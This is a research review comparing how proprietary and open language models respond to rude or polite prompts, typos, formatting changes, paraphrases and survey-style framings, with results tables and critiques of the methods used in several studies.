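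These two refusal patterns move the index in opposite directions, because refusing both sentences counts as equal treatment and refusing only one counts as bias. From level 2 to level 1, the index for gender rose from 11.57 to 25.62 for Llama 2-Chat and fell from 32.64 to 25.62 for GPT-3.5. Refusals may account for much of both changes, so the index doesn't reliably show whether rudeness made either model more prejudiced.

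The summarisation results complicate the explanation, because the same insult barely changed Llama 2-Chat's score. The models summarised 500 English news articles, and the level 1 prompt combined the insult with a threat about writing too much. Llama 2-Chat's ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary, was 20.02 at level 8, 20.28 at level 2 and 20.09 at level 1. GPT-3.5 had its highest score, 23.11, at level 1. Llama 2-Chat's average would have dropped sharply if it had refused nearly half of the articles, so the insult was not enough to make it refuse on every task. The insult may have had less effect alongside a long article, or the model may produce a summary more readily than a bare number.

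Rudeness did affect summary length. Llama 2-Chat's summaries averaged 84 words at level 8, 76 at level 4 and 83 at level 1. The paper describes a similar increase for GPT-3.5 under very rude prompts, but its results table shows a fall from 60 words at level 2 to 56 at level 1.

### The base model

The base model's score fell by only 2.90 points between levels 2 and 1, compared with 22.84 for Llama 2-Chat. Meta built the chat model by tuning the base model, so the large drop must have appeared with the tuning. That fits the refusal explanation, because only the chat model had Meta's safety training.

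Yin and colleagues conclude that SFT and RLHF are the main source of the model's sensitivity to politeness. Their comparison can't separate the effects of the two, because Llama 2-Chat had both. They also reworded the prompts for the base model so that it would produce usable answers, though they say they kept the meaning the same. The rewording is unlikely to explain a 20-point difference in the size of the drop, but it could easily affect the differences of one or two points at other politeness levels.

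### Chinese and Japanese exams

In the other two languages, Chinese and Japanese, the rudest prompt lowered GPT-3.5's score more than the open model's. For Chinese, the open model was ChatGLM3-6B and the exam was C-Eval. For Japanese, the open model was Swallow-70B, and the researchers made the exam by translating part of MMLU and adding questions on subjects such as Japanese history.

| Exam and model | Level 8 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
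|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, GPT-3.5 | 20.85 | 22.52 | 19.57 |
| Chinese, GPT-4 | 29.73 | 30.27 | 29.90 |
| Chinese, ChatGLM3-6B | 20.58 | 19.35 | 20.67 |
| Japanese, GPT-3.5 | 49.96 | 51.98 | 44.80 |
| Japanese, GPT-4 | 71.98 | 73.13 | 71.23 |
| Japanese, Swallow-70B | 38.23 | 38.62 | 33.30 |

The Chinese scores look low partly because the scoring tool used only some of the questions, so a perfect score was below 100. From level 2 to level 1, GPT-3.5 lost 2.95 points in Chinese while ChatGLM3 gained 1.32. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 lost 7.18 and Swallow lost 5.32.

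These results count against the idea that open models are generally more sensitive to rudeness. The most polite prompt also isn't always best, since GPT-3.5 scored higher at level 2 than at level 8 in both languages. Swallow, which also has 70 billion parameters but had no RLHF, showed no drop comparable to Llama 2-Chat's. But the two models were tested with different languages, questions and insults, so this is only weak evidence about RLHF.

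### Newer models

Studies of newer models mostly find smaller effects, and the differences between model families are less clear. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six MMLU subjects. They ran each question ten times in each of three tones. The rude prompts were milder than Yin and colleagues' level 1 and used prefixes such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

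The table shows how many points higher each model scored with a neutral prompt than with a very rude one, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Subjects | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sciences | 1.38 (−0.26 to 3.04) | 0.85 (−0.65 to 2.35) | 0.77 (−1.08 to 2.62) |
| Humanities | 1.08 (−0.12 to 2.29) | −0.46 (−1.70 to 0.78) | 1.94 (0.74 to 3.14) |

Only Llama's loss in the humanities is clearly different from zero. That loss is 0.86 points larger than GPT-4o mini's, but the difference is within the margin of error, so the results don't show that Llama is more sensitive than GPT. The evidence for a difference between Llama and Gemini is somewhat stronger.

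The largest loss in any one subject was 3.22 points, for Llama in philosophy. Cai and colleagues made 54 single-subject comparisons and found four significant differences. They didn't correct for the number of tests, and chance alone would produce about three significant differences at the threshold they used.

Rudeness has also appeared to help. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, found that GPT-4o scored 80.8% with very polite prompts and 84.8% with very rude ones, a difference of two questions out of 50. Running each tone ten times made the averages steadier but couldn't make up for the small number of questions. When they ran the same questions again in February 2026, GPT-4o's score no longer rose steadily with rudeness. It scored 82.2% with very polite prompts, 80.4% with neutral ones and 82.6% with very rude ones.

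*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) reports that rerun and also tested four models on 570 MMLU questions in seven tones, from flattering to threatening. The models had to answer with only a letter. Two months later, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) tested the same four models on 570 MMLU questions but told them to reason step by step. The spreads in the table cover all seven tones.

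| Model | Letter only: neutral | Letter only: threatening | Letter only: spread | Reasoning: neutral | Reasoning: threatening | Reasoning: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.33 | 79.28 | 2.05 | 87.84 | 88.72 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.37 | 71.25 | 11.12 | 86.37 | 86.91 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.42 | 90.74 | 1.32 | 90.12 | 88.56 | 2.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.88 | 64.21 | 12.46 | 88.25 | 87.02 | 2.99 |

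When the models answered with just a letter, a threat lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points and GPT-4o's by only 2. The two Gemini models also differed sharply from each other, so a model's maker did not reliably predict its sensitivity. Flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score more than a threat did, to 60.53. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that GPT-5-nano treats hostile text as a possible attack and diverts effort to safety checks, but they could not observe this and call their explanation speculative.

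GPT-5-nano's drop disappeared when the model reasoned step by step. Writing out the reasoning may have kept it on the task, but the prompts could also be responsible, because the researchers replaced all the tone prefixes with new ones of similar length. The earlier threats included "I will destroy you", while the new one warned that the model's environment would be wiped.

The new prefixes also mix tone with instructions, as Yin and colleagues' prompts did. The rude prefix includes instructions to answer immediately and add no extra text, which conflict with the instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4o's replies averaged 223 tokens with the rude prefix and 270 with the neutral one. Kumar and Dobariya attribute such differences to tone, but the instruction to add no extra text would also shorten the replies.

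In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) looked at the quality of written answers in English, Hindi and Spanish. They gave five models a set of 1,500 prompts, called PLUM, in five styles ranging from friendly to disrespectful. They also varied the earlier conversation, which was polite, rude or absent. Their quality score, from 0 to 1, averages eight automatic measures, such as readability, grammar and lack of toxicity, none of which checks whether an answer is correct.

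The analysis can't show whether one model reacted more than another to prompt style, because it treated the five models as repeated measurements of the same thing. Across the models, prompt style accounted for 7.8% of the variation in scores ($\eta^2$) in English and 5.2% in Hindi, neither of which was statistically significant. In Spanish it accounted for 24.5%, and blunt, challenging prompts scored 0.068 higher than friendly ones.

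Llama 3's average English scores for the five prompt styles had a range of 0.069, the same as GPT-4o mini's and smaller than DeepSeek-Chat's 0.076, although Mehta and colleagues call Llama 3 the most tone-sensitive model. Llama 3 did best with blunt, challenging prompts, the opposite of what Llama 2-Chat's exam results would suggest.

Llama and GPT differed more clearly in how they responded to the tone of the earlier conversation. In English, Llama 3 scored 0.639 after a polite conversation and 0.578 after a rude one, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.620 and 0.611. Without margins of error for the individual models, it is hard to know how much of that difference would remain if the experiment were repeated.

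## Is GPT-3.5 steadier when only the wording or layout changes?

GPT-3.5's scores usually moved less than the open models' when researchers changed only the wording or layout of a prompt, but the size of the gap varied by study. The gap was wide in a test of prompt layout, though the Llama 2 models in that test were almost certainly base models. It was also wide in a test of typos and swapped words, where the open models often failed the task even with a clean prompt. The gap was smaller when chat models answered paraphrases of real requests, and the largest Llama 2-Chat model had better worst-case performance than GPT-3.5.

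### Separators, capitals and spacing

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed parts of a prompt that carry no meaning. For example, a prompt can print the labels "Passage:" and "Answer:" in capitals, replace their colons with dashes or add a space, and it can mark answer options I and II instead of A and B. The researchers tried such formats on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with worked examples in every prompt, and measured how much performance varied between formats on each task.

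The paper's best-known figure is a 76-point spread for Llama 2 13B, while GPT-3.5's largest spread was 56 points. The two aren't comparable, because the first comes from 10 formats per task and the second from 320, and adding formats can widen a spread but never narrow it. Llama 2 70B is a better comparison for GPT-3.5 because the researchers also searched 320 formats for it, using an algorithm that looks for the best and worst formats without scoring each one on every question.

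| | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formats per task | 10 | 320 | 320 |
| Scoring method | Probability ranking | Probability ranking | Prefix matching |
| Median spread | not given for 13B alone | 17.1 | 6.4 |
| Spread on the most sensitive quarter of tasks | not given for 13B alone | 29.2 or more | 14.8 or more |
| Largest spread | 76 | 87.6 | 56.2 |

The scoring still differs between the last two columns. For Llama 2, Sclar and colleagues used probability ranking, which takes the valid answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. They couldn't get the full probabilities from OpenAI, so they used prefix matching for GPT-3.5, which marks a reply correct if it begins with the right answer. Prefix matching is harsher because a reply that names none of the options counts as wrong. It gave the smaller open models median spreads of 12 to 28 points, compared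 with an overall median of 7.5 under probability ranking. GPT-3.5 had a smaller spread than Llama 2 even though prefix matching is normally the less stable method, so the difference in scoring probably doesn't explain the result.

A bigger problem is that the paper almost certainly compares Llama 2 base models with a tuned GPT-3.5. It lists the Llama 2 models by their plain names and never calls them chat models, although it does distinguish Falcon-7B from Falcon-7B-Instruct. The researchers also ran the 70B model in a compressed form, which may have affected its stability. Their results are good evidence that GPT-3.5 was steadier than the Llama 2 base models, but they don't show how steady Llama 2-Chat would have been, and the researchers didn't test Vicuna.

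One task shows how much the scoring method matters. The model read a short passage and said which of four kinds of stereotype it involved. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% under probability ranking but lowered it from 61.2% to 33.2% under prefix matching. The paper doesn't name the model beside either pair of scores, so the two results may come from different models, but even so, neither format is clearly better.

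A low score under prefix matching often meant that the model had given no valid answer. Across tasks and formats, the accuracy of Llama 2 7B and 13B correlated at 0.64 to 0.76 with the share of replies that matched any option. Vicuna's empty answers on TruthfulQA followed a similar pattern.

Changing the format could also change which model scored higher. When either Llama 2 13B or 70B beat the other by at least 2 points with one format, there was a 14.1% chance that the loser would win by at least 2 points with a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so chance variation in the questions explains few of them. When one format beat another on Llama 2 7B, it also did so on 13B only 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

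### Paraphrases of real requests

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-1106) with the chat versions of Llama 2 in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They took a small set of varied user requests and had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, which people then checked and corrected.

These requests have no single right answer, so GPT-4 Turbo judged each reply against one of its own. The score is a win rate, where 50 means that the judge considers the two replies equally good. If $s(m,p,x)$ is the score of model $m$ on wording $p$ of request $x$, and there are $N$ requests, the worst-case score is

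$$\text{worst}(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\min_{p}\, s(m,p,x)$$

The worst-case score is what a user would get by happening to choose the worst of the eleven wordings every time. The best-case score uses the maximum instead of the minimum. The last two columns below can be calculated from the others.

| Model | Worst | Best | Average | Standard deviation | Spread | Worst as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
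| GPT-3.5 | 5.44 | 39.88 | 19.96 | 12.86 | 34.44 | 27% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 5.42 | 43.54 | 19.52 | 13.32 | 38.12 | 28% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 4.83 | 52.05 | 23.97 | 16.25 | 47.22 | 20% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 9.38 | 54.86 | 29.18 | 15.61 | 45.48 | 32% |

Llama 2-Chat 70B's worst case is almost 4 points better than GPT-3.5's, and it keeps a larger share of its average score in that case. Its spread is 11 points wider because its best case is 15 points higher. GPT-3.5's smaller spread is therefore no reason to prefer it for these requests.

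The standard deviation as a share of the average gives the same result, at 53% for Llama 2-Chat 70B and 64% for GPT-3.5. Only the 13B model clearly looks less steady than GPT-3.5, with a wider spread and a lower worst case despite a higher average.

Llama 2-Chat 7B is the clearest comparison because its average score is within half a point of GPT-3.5's, although Llama 2 scores 8 points higher on the original wordings. Their worst-case scores are nearly equal, and their standard deviations differ by less than half a point. This study therefore found little difference in sensitivity to paraphrase between two chat models of similar quality.

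The spreads are so wide partly because Cao and colleagues took the best and worst wording separately for each request. The spread also grew with the number of wordings. For Llama 2-Chat 70B, it averaged 16.3 points with two wordings, 33.6 with five and 45.5 with all eleven. The paper gives no error bars, so some of the spread may come from the judge or from random generation.

Some paraphrases may also have changed the task slightly. In the paper's example of a sensitive request, the user asks whether an email is spam, based on its subject line, "Dermatologists don't like her!" Llama 2-Chat 7B replied that it probably was spam and scored 0.99 out of 1. Given a paraphrase with the instruction to examine the email's "topic", the model replied that the email was probably not spam, praised its grammar and spelling, and scored 0.0005. A person would probably treat the two requests as the same,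 but "topic" suggests looking at what the email is about, and the model had only its subject line.

### Do the models prefer the same wordings?

If the same wordings were bad for every model, researchers could avoid them. Cao and colleagues tested this by ranking the eleven wordings of each request separately for each model and measuring how well the rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's $W$, is

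$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}}, \qquad S = \sum_i (\bar{R}-R_i)^2, \qquad S_{\max} = \tfrac{1}{12}\,n\,(n^2-1)\,k^2$$

where $k$ is the number of models, $n$ the number of wordings, $R_i$ the sum of the ranks that the models give to wording $i$, and $\bar{R}$ the average of those sums. If all the models rank the wordings identically, the sums lie as far apart as possible, $S$ reaches its maximum and $W$ is 1. If the rankings cancel each other out, the sums are equal and $W$ is 0.

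The average $W$ was 0.443 for the three Llama 2-Chat models and 0.238 for all seven models in the study, which also included Mistral and two Gemma models. Cao and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate within the Llama family and much weaker across all models.

That reading makes the Llama models look more alike than they were, because unrelated rankings don't give a $W$ of 0. They give $1/k$ on average, or 0.33 for three models and 0.14 for seven. A fairer comparison converts $W$ into the average rank correlation between pairs of models:

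$$\bar{r} = \frac{kW-1}{k-1}$$

The rank correlation is 0.16 for the Llama family and 0.11 for all seven models, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The two Gemma models had a $W$ of 0.548, which the paper's scale counts as strong agreement, but their rank correlation is only 0.10. A researcher who finds a wording that suits one model therefore learns very little about whether it will suit another, even in the same family.

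The worst wordings overlapped just as little across models. All three Llama 2-Chat models had the same worst wording for only about 2% of requests, compared with about 0.8% expected by chance.

The models couldn't identify which wordings worked best for them either. Cao and colleagues showed each model two versions of a request and asked which would help it give the better reply. GPT-3.5 picked the right one 50.2% of the time and Llama 2-Chat 70B 53.0%. When the choice was between the best and worst wordings, accuracy was still only 51.0% for GPT-3.5 and 58.9% for Llama 2-Chat 70B. Having Llama 2-Chat 70B rewrite each request as it preferred cut its average score from 29.18 to 15.65.

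### Typos and swapped words

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the widest gap between GPT-3.5 and the open chat models. The researchers altered the instruction in a prompt and left the question unchanged. They introduced typos, such as "iestructor" for "instructor", swapped words for near-synonyms, added irrelevant text such as "and false is not true", or wrote the instruction in another language and translated it into English.

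They measured the damage with the performance drop rate (PDR), which is the share of the original score that a model loses:

$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{score with the altered prompt}}{\text{score with the original prompt}}$$

A model whose score falls from 80 to 60 has a PDR of 0.25, while one whose score falls from 20 to 5 has a PDR of 0.75, even though it loses fewer points.

The average PDR was 0.69 for Vicuna 13B, 0.51 for Llama 2-Chat 13B, 0.18 for GPT-3.5 and 0.08 for GPT-4. Among Vicuna, Llama 2-Chat and GPT-3.5, Vicuna's performance dropped the most and GPT-3.5's the least under every type of alteration. One method of replacing words did the most damage, with a PDR of 0.84 for Vicuna, 0.74 for Llama 2-Chat and 0.34 for GPT-3.5. The Vicuna tested was an early version built on Llama 1, so it didn't share a base model with Llama 2-Chat.

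The averages don't cover the same tests. Zhu and colleagues used 13 datasets for GPT-3.5 but dropped four of them (a reading test, two translation sets and a set of mathematics problems) for the two open models, whose output on those was meaningless. GPT-3.5's average PDR on the nine shared datasets is 0.17, so the omission barely affects the comparison. However, the open models had trouble with the four omitted tasks even before anyone altered the prompt.

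They had trouble with many of the remaining tasks too, as the scores with unaltered prompts show.

| Dataset | Vicuna: score | Vicuna: PDR | Llama 2-Chat: score | Llama 2-Chat: PDR | GPT-3.5: score | GPT-3.5: PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 21.12 | 0.83 | 90.25 | 0.24 | 92.91 | 0.17 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 35.28 | 0.81 | 74.53 | 0.38 | 78.91 | 0.21 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 24.74 | 0.51 | 23.23 | 0.59 | 81.49 | 0.16 |
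| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 27.76 | 0.87 | 14.90 | 0.51 | 77.53 | 0.25 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 15.31 | 0.41 | 36.05 | 0.28 | 63.33 | 0.14 |

The first four datasets have two possible answers, so guessing would score around 50. Vicuna scored far below that on all four, and Llama 2-Chat did so on two, probably because many of their replies didn't contain an answer that the scoring rule could recognise.

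Llama 2-Chat started within 5 points of GPT-3.5 on film reviews and grammar. It lost 24% of its score on film reviews and 38% on grammar, while GPT-3.5 lost 17% and 21%. Llama 2-Chat was still more sensitive, but the gap was far smaller than in the overall averages, where it lost 51% and GPT-3.5 lost 18%.

Part of Vicuna's loss may come from how the researchers chose the prompts. They wrote ten prompts of each type, kept the three that worked best for each model and then altered those. The top three scored well partly by luck, so almost any change will tend to bring the score back towards the average. On the grammar task, Vicuna averaged 35.28 with a standard deviation of 20.12. If the scores for ten prompts follow a bell curve with those values, the best three will average about 56.7. A fall from there to 35.28 would give a PDR of 0.38, almost half of the 0.81 in the table, even if typos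 did no harm. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 gives about 0.02. Vicuna still reacted strongly to the choice of prompt, but its loss does not establish that typos in particular confused it.

Ordinary differences between prompts had much less effect on Llama 2-Chat. With unaltered prompts, the standard deviation of its scores was smaller than GPT-3.5's on four of the nine shared datasets, including film reviews (2.23 against 3.32), while Vicuna's was larger than GPT-3.5's on all nine. Llama 2-Chat's high PDR therefore reflects a search for harmful changes more than the variation a user would meet by chance.

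Zhu and colleagues looked for alterations that hurt the model under test, and these did little damage to other models. Word swaps found by testing GPT-3.5 had an average PDR of only 0.08 on Vicuna, compared with 0.84 for swaps found by testing Vicuna itself. The team tested GPT-4 only with prompts made to hurt GPT-3.5, so its PDR of 0.08 probably makes it look more robust than it is.

Some of the swaps changed the task, such as one that turned "calculate the answer" into "calculate the address". But five human judges accepted at least 85% of a sample of altered prompts as equivalent to the originals, and the average PDR stayed high when the researchers removed the prompts that people rejected.

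Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023) also found a link between low accuracy and instability in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* They altered the question rather than the instruction and counted how often the model departed from its most common answer. Across six models and several prompt styles, this rate correlated with accuracy at −0.88. On a test of common sense, the rate was 0.31 for text-davinci-003, an earlier GPT-3.5 model, 0.33 for Llama 2-Chat 13B and 0.36 for the 7B version. Altering a question can change its correct answer, so this isn't strictly a test of framing. But it suggests that GPT-3.5 was steadier partly because it was better at the tasks.

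### Are newer and larger models steadier?

Later studies find that larger models are often steadier, with many exceptions. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, tested eight open models with 12 prompts for each question. They turned off random generation, so the differences came from the prompts. Their measure, PromptSensiScore, is the chance that two of the prompts, picked at random, give one right answer and one wrong answer to the same question. If $c$ of the 12 answers to a question are right, the score for that question is

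$$S = \frac{c\,(12-c)}{66}$$

and the model's score is the average over all questions. A question that the model always gets right scores 0, as does one that it always gets wrong. A single wrong answer out of 12 gives 0.17. Unlike the spread of benchmark scores, this measure picks up changes that cancel out across questions.

Llama 3 70B was the steadiest of the eight models, which fits the abstract's claim that larger models were more robust. But two smaller models came next, Llama 3 8B and the 7B version of InternLM2, a Chinese open model. The Qwen1.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters were about equally sensitive. Adding worked examples made the Qwen1.5 models steadier, and the first example helped most.

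On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the proprietary models were more sensitive to prompt changes than the Llama 3 models. GPT-4o scored 0.15 for sensitivity and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.14, while Llama 3 70B scored 0.07 and Llama 3 8B 0.10. GPT-4o was also the most accurate of the four, at 79.8% against 70.8% for Llama 3 70B. Zhuo and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved some hard problems with certain prompts, while Llama 3 70B tended to fail them with every prompt, which counts as low sensitivity.

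The same paper offers a partial explanation of why some questions are more sensitive than others. In three open models, the probability of the chosen answer was highest on the questions where the prompt made little difference. For InternLM2 20B, this probability averaged 0.88 on the steadiest questions and 0.53 on the most sensitive ones. When one answer is only slightly more probable than another, a small change in wording may be enough to change which one the model chooses.

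Whether larger models are steadier can also depend on the measure. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) repeats Cao and colleagues' finding that the standard deviation rose slightly from Llama 2-Chat 7B to 70B as the average improved, but as a share of the average it fell from 68% to 53%. Size may also affect which part of a prompt a model is more sensitive to. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) measured how far an altered prompt moved a model's internal representation of the text. In the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, smaller models reacted more to changes in the second half of the prompt template, and larger ones to changes in the first half.

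*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison of open and proprietary models. It alters the prompts in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows how many points each model lost under the worst change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks. "Padding" means stray characters such as spaces or quotation marks around the prompt, and "added context" includes personas and emotional phrases.

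| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

Llama 3.1 8B was by far the most fragile on average, but GPT-5 lost more than Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Typos hurt every model by a similar amount. Padding hurt the two proprietary models less than the others, but GPT-5 was the only model in the table to lose more than a point to paraphrasing. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases. They suggest this may have made the questions easier by standardising their language, so the low losses from paraphrasing may not hold when people reword the questions.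 They also ran GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and it might have been steadier with more reasoning.

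## Do the models differ on framings that are known to sway people?

GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2-Chat model both shifted towards the answer that a leading question suggested, but GPT-3.5 reacted far more strongly to questions that used the word "forbid". Neither matched the human pattern on all five survey effects that Tjuatja and colleagues tested in 2023. In later studies, large open models and proprietary ones contradicted themselves about equally often when a question was reversed, though sometimes in opposite directions. None of these studies included Vicuna.

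### Five effects from opinion surveys

Tjuatja and colleagues built 2,578 pairs of questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. In 739 pairs, the second version had a change that shifts people's answers, and in the rest it had typing errors or scrambled letters. The researchers repeated any request that didn't produce a valid option letter, so refusals and empty answers, which complicate the results on exams and TruthfulQA, can't explain the differences here.

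The nine models were Llama 2 base and Llama 2-Chat in three sizes each, two versions of GPT-3.5, and Solar, another company's instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 70B.

Acquiescence is people's tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. For example, an acquiescent respondent says more often that the country has grown more united when asked a leading question that begins with "Wouldn't you agree".

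The allow/forbid asymmetry is people's reluctance to forbid things that they also wouldn't allow. For example, one question asks whether it is good for US colleges to accept international students, and the reworded version asks whether colleges should "be forbidden" from doing so. A "no" to the first should match a "yes" to the second, but people tend to say "no" to the first more readily than "yes" to the second.

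The other three changes alter the list of answers by reversing its order, adding a "don't know" option, or removing the middle of the scale. The table gives the average effects. A positive number means the model shifted in the same direction as people do, and "ns" means the effect is not significantly different from zero. The units are presumably percentage points rather than counts of answers, since some of the paper's figures exceed 50, the number of answers collected for each question.

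| Change | Llama 2-Chat 7B | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Llama 2-Chat 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading question | +1.1 (ns) | +1.9 (ns) | +11.1 | +5.5 | +6.5 |
| "Forbid" for "allow" | −7.1 (ns) | −7.3 (ns) | +4.0 (ns) | +25.3 | +8.6 (ns) |
| Options reversed | −9.8 | −9.3 | −0.5 (ns) | −2.7 (ns) | −11.1 |
| "Don't know" added | −1.3 (ns) | −0.2 (ns) | +1.6 | −11.9 | +0.1 (ns) |
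| Middle option removed | +20.1 | +21.3 | +26.5 | +25.0 | +2.0 (ns) |

GPT-3.5 here is gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, and GPT-3.5 Instruct is a related model for single requests instead of dialogue. The two differ from each other about as much as either differs from Llama 2-Chat, so the table doesn't show one pattern for GPT models and another for Llama models.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat 70B differ most clearly on "forbid", where the gap is 21 points. The reported p-values imply a standard error of at most about 6.7 points for each model, so the gap is a little over twice the standard error of the difference if the two estimates are independent. The gap on leading questions is under 6 points and could easily be due to chance.

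The two models also reacted differently to a "don't know" option. Offering one draws some people away from the middle of the scale, but GPT-3.5 chose the middle about 12 points more often when "don't know" was available. When the middle option was removed, both models shifted strongly in the same direction as people do. Part of that shift is unavoidable, because answers that used to go to the middle have to go somewhere else.

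The first two rows are harder to interpret because there are only 40 allow/forbid pairs, and some of them ask two different questions. In one published example, the original question is about advertisers using facial recognition, and the changed one is about employers using it to track attendance. Both models saw the same pairs, so they did react differently, but the word "forbid" may not be the only reason.

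Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objects to the leading questions because a "yes" to "wouldn't you agree" can be ambiguous in English, and the negative form also affects how people answer.

### Base models, chat models and typing errors

Chat models mostly shifted less than their base models in response to the five framings known to sway people. In the full results, Llama 2-Chat shifted less than its base model in 11 of 15 comparisons, regardless of the direction of the shift. Three of the four exceptions came from removing the middle option.

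The contrast was largest on "forbid", where the base models scored between −42 and −60. In the published examples, "Yes" is option A in both versions of the question, so a model that always chose A would score −100. A tendency to choose A or "yes" could therefore explain the base models' large effect, even if the word "forbid" had no particular influence on their answers.

Typing errors and scrambled letters had the opposite result. Tjuatja and colleagues report that where both the base and chat models reacted significantly, the chat model reacted more in 23 of 29 settings, and its effect was 81% larger on average. The paper's appendix table shows only 20 such settings, with a larger chat effect in 17, and all 20 involve the 7B or 13B models. The evidence at 70B is thin, since the base model reacted significantly in one of 15 settings and the chat model in four. The next section considers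 whether the tuning caused this.

Scrambling letters in the acquiescence questions affected GPT-3.5 more than any Llama 2-Chat model. Two ways of scrambling them made GPT-3.5 choose the first option 29 and 19 points less often. The drops were about 12 and 5 points for Llama 2-Chat 7B and 13B, and the 70B model showed no significant change. The leading question itself had changed GPT-3.5's answers by only 5.5 points.

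Zhu and colleagues found the reverse order, but they altered the instruction instead of the question, and their tasks had right answers. An opinion question has no right answer to keep a model's responses stable once the text becomes hard to read.

Newer open models are also less consistent on opinion questions than on questions with a right answer. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, gave Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models many versions of each question and measured how often each model gave its most common answer. The average was 84.9% for questions with a right answer and 78.7% for questions about opinions or values. Reordering the options produced a gap of nearly 16 points (48.5% and 32.8%), while small spelling mistakes produced a gap of about 2 points (93.8% and 91.7%).

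### Putting a positive or negative spin on a statement

GPT-3.5 also responded least like people in a test of positive and negative framing. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) collected 500 positive and 500 negative sentences from Amazon reviews, a dataset they call WildFrame. GPT-4 then added a clause of the opposite sentiment to each sentence, as in "I won the highest prize, although I lost all my friends on the way". Five people and eleven models judged whether each expanded sentence was positive or negative overall.

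The added clause gives new information, so this isn't strictly a framing change, and switching to the opposite label isn't a mistake. The correlation with the human ratings indicates how closely a model matches people in which sentences make it switch. It was 0.52 for GPT-3.5, 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the two lowest correlations of the eleven models, below even the small open ones.

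With 1,000 sentences, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.02, so the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o could be due to chance, while the step to GPT-5-mini probably isn't. Model size doesn't explain the order, since the larger Llama and Mistral models matched people better than the smaller ones, but the larger Gemma model matched them worse.

A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that a model is easily swayed, because it doesn't measure how often the model switches. GPT-5-mini switched more readily than people on some sentences and less readily on others. Given "I love it! But it's too expensive", all the human raters stayed with "positive", but the model switched to "negative". Given a sentence about the trauma of child abuse that ended with a hopeful remark about resilience, people tended to follow the hopeful part, but the model didn't.

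A positive clause after a negative statement swayed people more than a negative clause after a positive statement, and the same was true of every model except GPT-4o.

### Agreeing with both questions or rejecting both

Models may differ in how often framing changes their answers and in which direction. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured frequency and direction separately in 14 models used to judge text. Each model was asked opposite questions about the same item, such as whether a comment is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. The items covered truthfulness, toxicity and grammar (1,000 each), and whether a reply gave real help towards a prohibited goal (300).

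A consistent judge says "yes" to exactly one of the two questions. If $p_{yy}$ is the share of items on which the model says "yes" to both, and $p_{nn}$ the share on which it says "no" to both, then

$$\text{inconsistency} = p_{yy} + p_{nn}, \qquad \text{lean} = \frac{p_{yy} - p_{nn}}{2}$$

The lean is a model's overall share of "yes" answers minus one half. It is positive if the model tends to agree with whatever it is asked and negative if it tends to disagree.

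| Model | Inconsistency (%) | Lean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.0 | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9 | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5 | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | −0.6 |
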